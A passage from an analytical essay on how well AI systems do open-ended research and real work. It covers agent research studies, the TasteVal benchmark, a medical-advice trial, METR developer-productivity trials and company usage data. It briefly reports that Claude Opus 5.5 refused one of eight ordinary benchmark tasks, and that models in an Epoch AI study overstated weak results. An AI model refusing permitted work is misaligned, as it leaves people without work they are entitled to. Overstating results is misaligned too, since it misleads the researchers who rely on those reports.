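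When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in its maker's own harness, Sol found a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The failures therefore don't come only from one model or one harness. Unlike Epoch AI's models, these agents didn't overstate weak results, and they dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

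### Choosing experiments when the score is known

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark covers the last two. Its eight tasks are secret, but they published a similar task that isn't in the benchmark. In that task, the researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages.

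The model under test describes an experiment to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it, and reports a score on practice data. The model keeps designing new experiments this way until it has used 40 hours on one GPU or 120 hours have passed. The final score is computed on separate, hidden data.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budgets. They compared models with the best human attempt on each task. If a model needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that took that expert 40, its efficiency is 2. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes the result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

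The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. The strongest experts were also more careful than Claude Fable 5.1 to account for chance. They first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

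### How the results fit together

All three studies supplied the question and limited the budget, but they differed in most other respects.

| | New training method | Unpublished questions | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and models | October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026, 20 models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Question | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
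| Method | Open, but it had to be new | Open | Open within each task's rules |
| Measure of success | Fixed score | Open, with the original authors as judges | Fixed score |
| Coding | Left to the model | Left to the agent | Fixed coding agent |
| Budget | 3,000 GPU-hours | Six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU time | 40 GPU-hours within 120 hours |

Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed, but that can't fully explain the difference in results. Opus 4.8, which wrote both of the rejected papers, had an efficiency of 0.84 on TasteVal, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, which is compatible with matching the best experts. The fixed coding agent doesn't explain the difference either, since Opus 4.8 scored 0.80 when it did its own coding. The same model was near expert level when it had a score to raise, but far below the conference's standard when it had to decide what would count as an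 answer. The two studies also differ in topic, scale and grading, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on a small scale by withholding the scoring rule, practice data and practice scores for four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores, so nobody knows how much they would have slowed down without them. The models identified what was missing and built their own test data in almost every run.

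The models in Epoch AI's study had a score, so the lack of one can't explain their failures. The study required them to invent something, which TasteVal doesn't. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by 18 models, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them or in the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a known part. TasteVal therefore shows that models can match experts at finding good combinations quickly. It doesn't show that people are more inventive, since the experts didn't need to invent anything and had little time to try.

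Newer models still fall short on some open-ended work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

### Few tasks, and authors as judges

Two failures are very little evidence about a success rate. If agents could answer a share *p* of such questions, they would fail on two with probability (1 − *p*)², which is above 5% for any *p* below about 78%. Repeating one question with another model adds information about models but not about other questions. Epoch AI's study is based on a single human invention. TasteVal has eight tasks, but its interval is still wide, mostly because a model's efficiency can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

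The agents' logs make the July study more informative than its two grades alone would, because they show where the work went wrong. But interpreting the logs takes judgment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than other failures, and that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to abandon a conclusion.

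The grading is open to a similar objection. The graders had co-authored the study and spent months on their own answers, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. They didn't grade another human team's paper on the same question, so it isn't clear how generous they would have been to one.

Blind review avoids some of these biases, but it is noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. Blind review also lets a developer submit many papers and publicise the one that gets in. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper by a system called The AI Scientist passed the first round of review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues,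 the developers of one version of the system entered three manuscripts in 2025, and one passed. If each manuscript had only a 30% chance of passing, at least one of the three would pass about 66% of the time.

The original authors can judge better than most reviewers whether a paper answers their question, but they are less reliable judges of an approach they would never have chosen. Bias probably didn't change the verdict in these two cases, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and both papers broke the conference's page limit. A closer result would call for a stricter test, in which the authors graded papers by agents and by other researchers without knowing who wrote each one.

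### Judging which question is worth asking

None of the three studies tested whether a model can choose a good question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) comes closer, with a benchmark in which models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the confidence interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. The researchers' preferences are also predictions. Nobody carried out both projects in a pair, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have picked the project that would have taught people more.

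Developers already leave some of these choices to models. Anthropic says, according to The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" and that Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both accounts can be true. If a person decides to study how models learn from their mistakes and a model then chooses the next hundred experiments, the person has made only about 1% of the decisions, but the experiments are worth little if that one was a poor choice.

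## Trials and records of AI used in real work

When a person sets the direction and a model does the rest, the result depends on both, but most benchmarks test the model alone. A randomised trial can test the combination by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably an effect of the AI. Companies and online platforms also keep records of how people use AI. These records cover far more work than any trial, but the people in them chose when to use AI, which makes its effect harder to identify.

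### Ten medical scenarios

In 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford tested whether language models help people decide what to do about worrying symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, report the results for 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

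Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the model users but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

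Some of the models' success disappeared during the conversations. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | Talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out facts the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

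Participants also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Examination scores could not have predicted this, because examination questions omit both of the steps at which people and models failed. The question writer has already collected the symptoms and left out most of the irrelevant details, and the test ends when the model picks an option. Two models with the same near-perfect score could differ greatly in how well they ask about a missing symptom or explain which of three possibilities is urgent. Bean and colleagues checked this by giving the models 236 examination questions about the conditions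 in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with their help. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions, while participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Simulated patients were not a much better guide. When another model played the participant, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its results across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about Pu and colleagues' experiment with incomplete instructions, in which the simulated user could supply every missing detail on request. A real patient may not know that a stiff neck matters, or may mention it only if asked in the right way.

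The models in the trial lacked a complete starting state. A vague goal doesn't explain the failures, because the trial had a definite answer key. People with medical training also have difficulty using these models. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

However, the participants were not ill, and £2.25 gave them little reason to persist with a confusing conversation. The models are also old, as data collection ended in October 2024 and the paper appeared in February 2026. At METR's long-run rate of doubling every seven months, the time horizon of leading models on software tasks would have grown about fivefold over those 16 months. Newer models may produce better questions, but higher examination scores are not evidence that they do.

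### Developers who thought they were faster

METR ran the best-known trial with professionals in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, such as jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

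The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. The error in the developers' own estimates still matters because many claims about AI at work rest on such estimates. In a survey from May 2026, the median increase respondents reported was three times for their speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

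METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR (2026) describes the data as only very weak evidence of how much the tools had improved. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, therefore objects to posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity gain.

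The design had stopped working because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 92 hours with AI and 110 without, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

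METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and its *February 2026 progress report* concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a time saving of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

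Other problems would remain even if everyone had taken part. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long either task had taken. Some also switched to tasks that suited AI when they had it. If AI cuts a task from 20 hours to 2, it doesn't save the developer 18 hours if they would never have started the task without it.

METR is considering several replacements, including short, better-paid experiments and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. It could also give everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back. But METR would then have to write the instructions, and professionals would no longer bring their own work and their own understanding of its purpose, which was one of the trial's advantages over a benchmark.

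### What companies' records can show

Records of AI use avoid the delay of a trial, and they include the enthusiasts who were missing from METR's trial. Google DeepMind released such figures in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress.

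The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the job it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems as of May 2026. That doesn't conflict with DeepMind's 88%, because an engineer can decide what a change should achieve and leave all the typing to a model. The 88% is also hard to interpret, because a record that a person took part in a change doesn't show what would have happened without them. The figure could also stay at 88% while models improve, if engineers use the better models for harder changes.

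In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account seems to conflict with the October report, but both could be true if each advance is harder than the last and AI is keeping progress steady. We can't tell from the company's own trend, because there is no record of how DeepMind would have progressed without AI.

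### What freelance markets and chat records can show

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) adds that, among postings in the same subcategory and month, fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related work, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients are probably buying bigger jobs and paying about the same per hour. These are associations, and clients with large projects may simply be more likely to mention AI.

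A separate study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. Clients may care less about who does a task once AI can help almost anyone do it passably. The jobs themselves may also have become simpler, which Siddiq and Zhang couldn't check because they had no data on job postings.

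Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* argues that the freelancers at risk are those who sell narrowly defined tasks that a client can describe clearly and compare easily, such as translating a document or designing a basic logo. These tasks only partly match the category of well-defined work. A logo has no single correct answer, but a client can easily ask for one and see at once whether it is acceptable.

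Demand for professionals' work can also fall well before AI matches them. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare AI agents' work with a freelancer's, and by that standard the best agent still fails about five projects in six. But a café owner who would once have paid a freelancer $80 for a poster may accept a worse one that costs nothing, so the freelancer loses the job even though the benchmark would count the AI's poster as a failure.

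Chat records show that people also ask AI questions that are much less well defined than textbook exercises. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decisions made up 21.6% of work-related use in the United States, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. But a record of questions doesn't show whether the answers were good, and the participants in the medical trial would have left the same kind of record.

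### An AI shopkeeper

A company can also test an AI system by giving it a whole job. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring Claude to look up an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

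In the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

A shop run for profit has a clear test of success in its balance, but the shopkeeper sees the result only after making the decisions, and customers have reasons to push for bad ones. A case report is useful for revealing failures like these, which test builders may not have thought to include. It can't show how common they would be in other shops, or how a human shopkeeper would have handled colleagues trying to get free goods. Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the procedures between the two phases, so the report can't show how much each change helped.

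### Turning vague aims into assignments

Claude's pricing procedure is a small example of how AI can help with ill-defined work. Workers can reorganise a job so that people set the aims, write clear assignments and check the results, while AI carries out the assignments. AI that is strong only on well-defined tasks could then change a profession even if it couldn't do all of the work.

Suppose a consultant spends 40 hours on a report, 10 of them finding out what the client wants, 25 doing the analysis and 5 checking it. With AI, the analysis takes only one hour of the consultant's time. Finding out what the client wants now takes 12 hours because the instructions have to be more explicit, and checking takes 8 because the work is unfamiliar. The report takes 21 hours in total, just over half as long as before, even though AI did none of the work of defining the problem.

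Whether the profession then needs fewer consultants depends on how many more reports clients buy at a lower price. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) makes this point about occupations in general and adds that people may remain essential because customers want to deal with a person or because an institution needs someone to hold accountable.

Some evidence suggests that such reorganisation is happening. METR's developers chose tasks that suited AI, and DeepMind's engineers steer changes that they mostly don't write. But the arrangement is worthwhile only while the extra specifying and checking take less time than AI saves. A developer who has maintained a project for ten years may find it quicker to fix a fault than to explain all the requirements for a good fix.

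Some aims also become clear only during the work. Reitman's composer discovered many of his requirements at the piano, and an architect may learn what a client wants by drawing something the client dislikes. AI can help by producing ten drawings for the client to reject, but only if somebody considers why the client rejected each one. An architect who leaves the drawing to AI and waits for a finished plan may never discover those requirements.

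People don't always write clear assignments, either. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks from another occupation, such as a salesperson exploring data that might once have gone to an analyst. A later OpenAI analysis of more than 1.5 million messages, described in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), found that requests for such tasks were on average 20 characters shorter than requests for people's own work, though they included examples and background more often. A marketer who asks for a contract review may not know which facts a lawyer would want, much as the participants in the medical trial didn't know which symptoms mattered.

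Workers who had used AI for a task outside their job in one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) suggests that jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same. Repeated use shows that people found the results useful enough to continue, but it doesn't show that the work was sound, because some errors, such as a flaw in a contract, may not be discovered for years.

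The reply also depends on there being people who can define problems well, and many of them learned by doing small, well-defined jobs. On Upwork, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026 while the whole market fell by 19.1%, so entry-level work lost about an eighth of its share of the market, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms. The structural engineers whom Gainsburg observed had also started with small, standard parts of projects. If firms give those parts to AI, new engineers will need another way to learn when it is safe to treat a joint as rigid.
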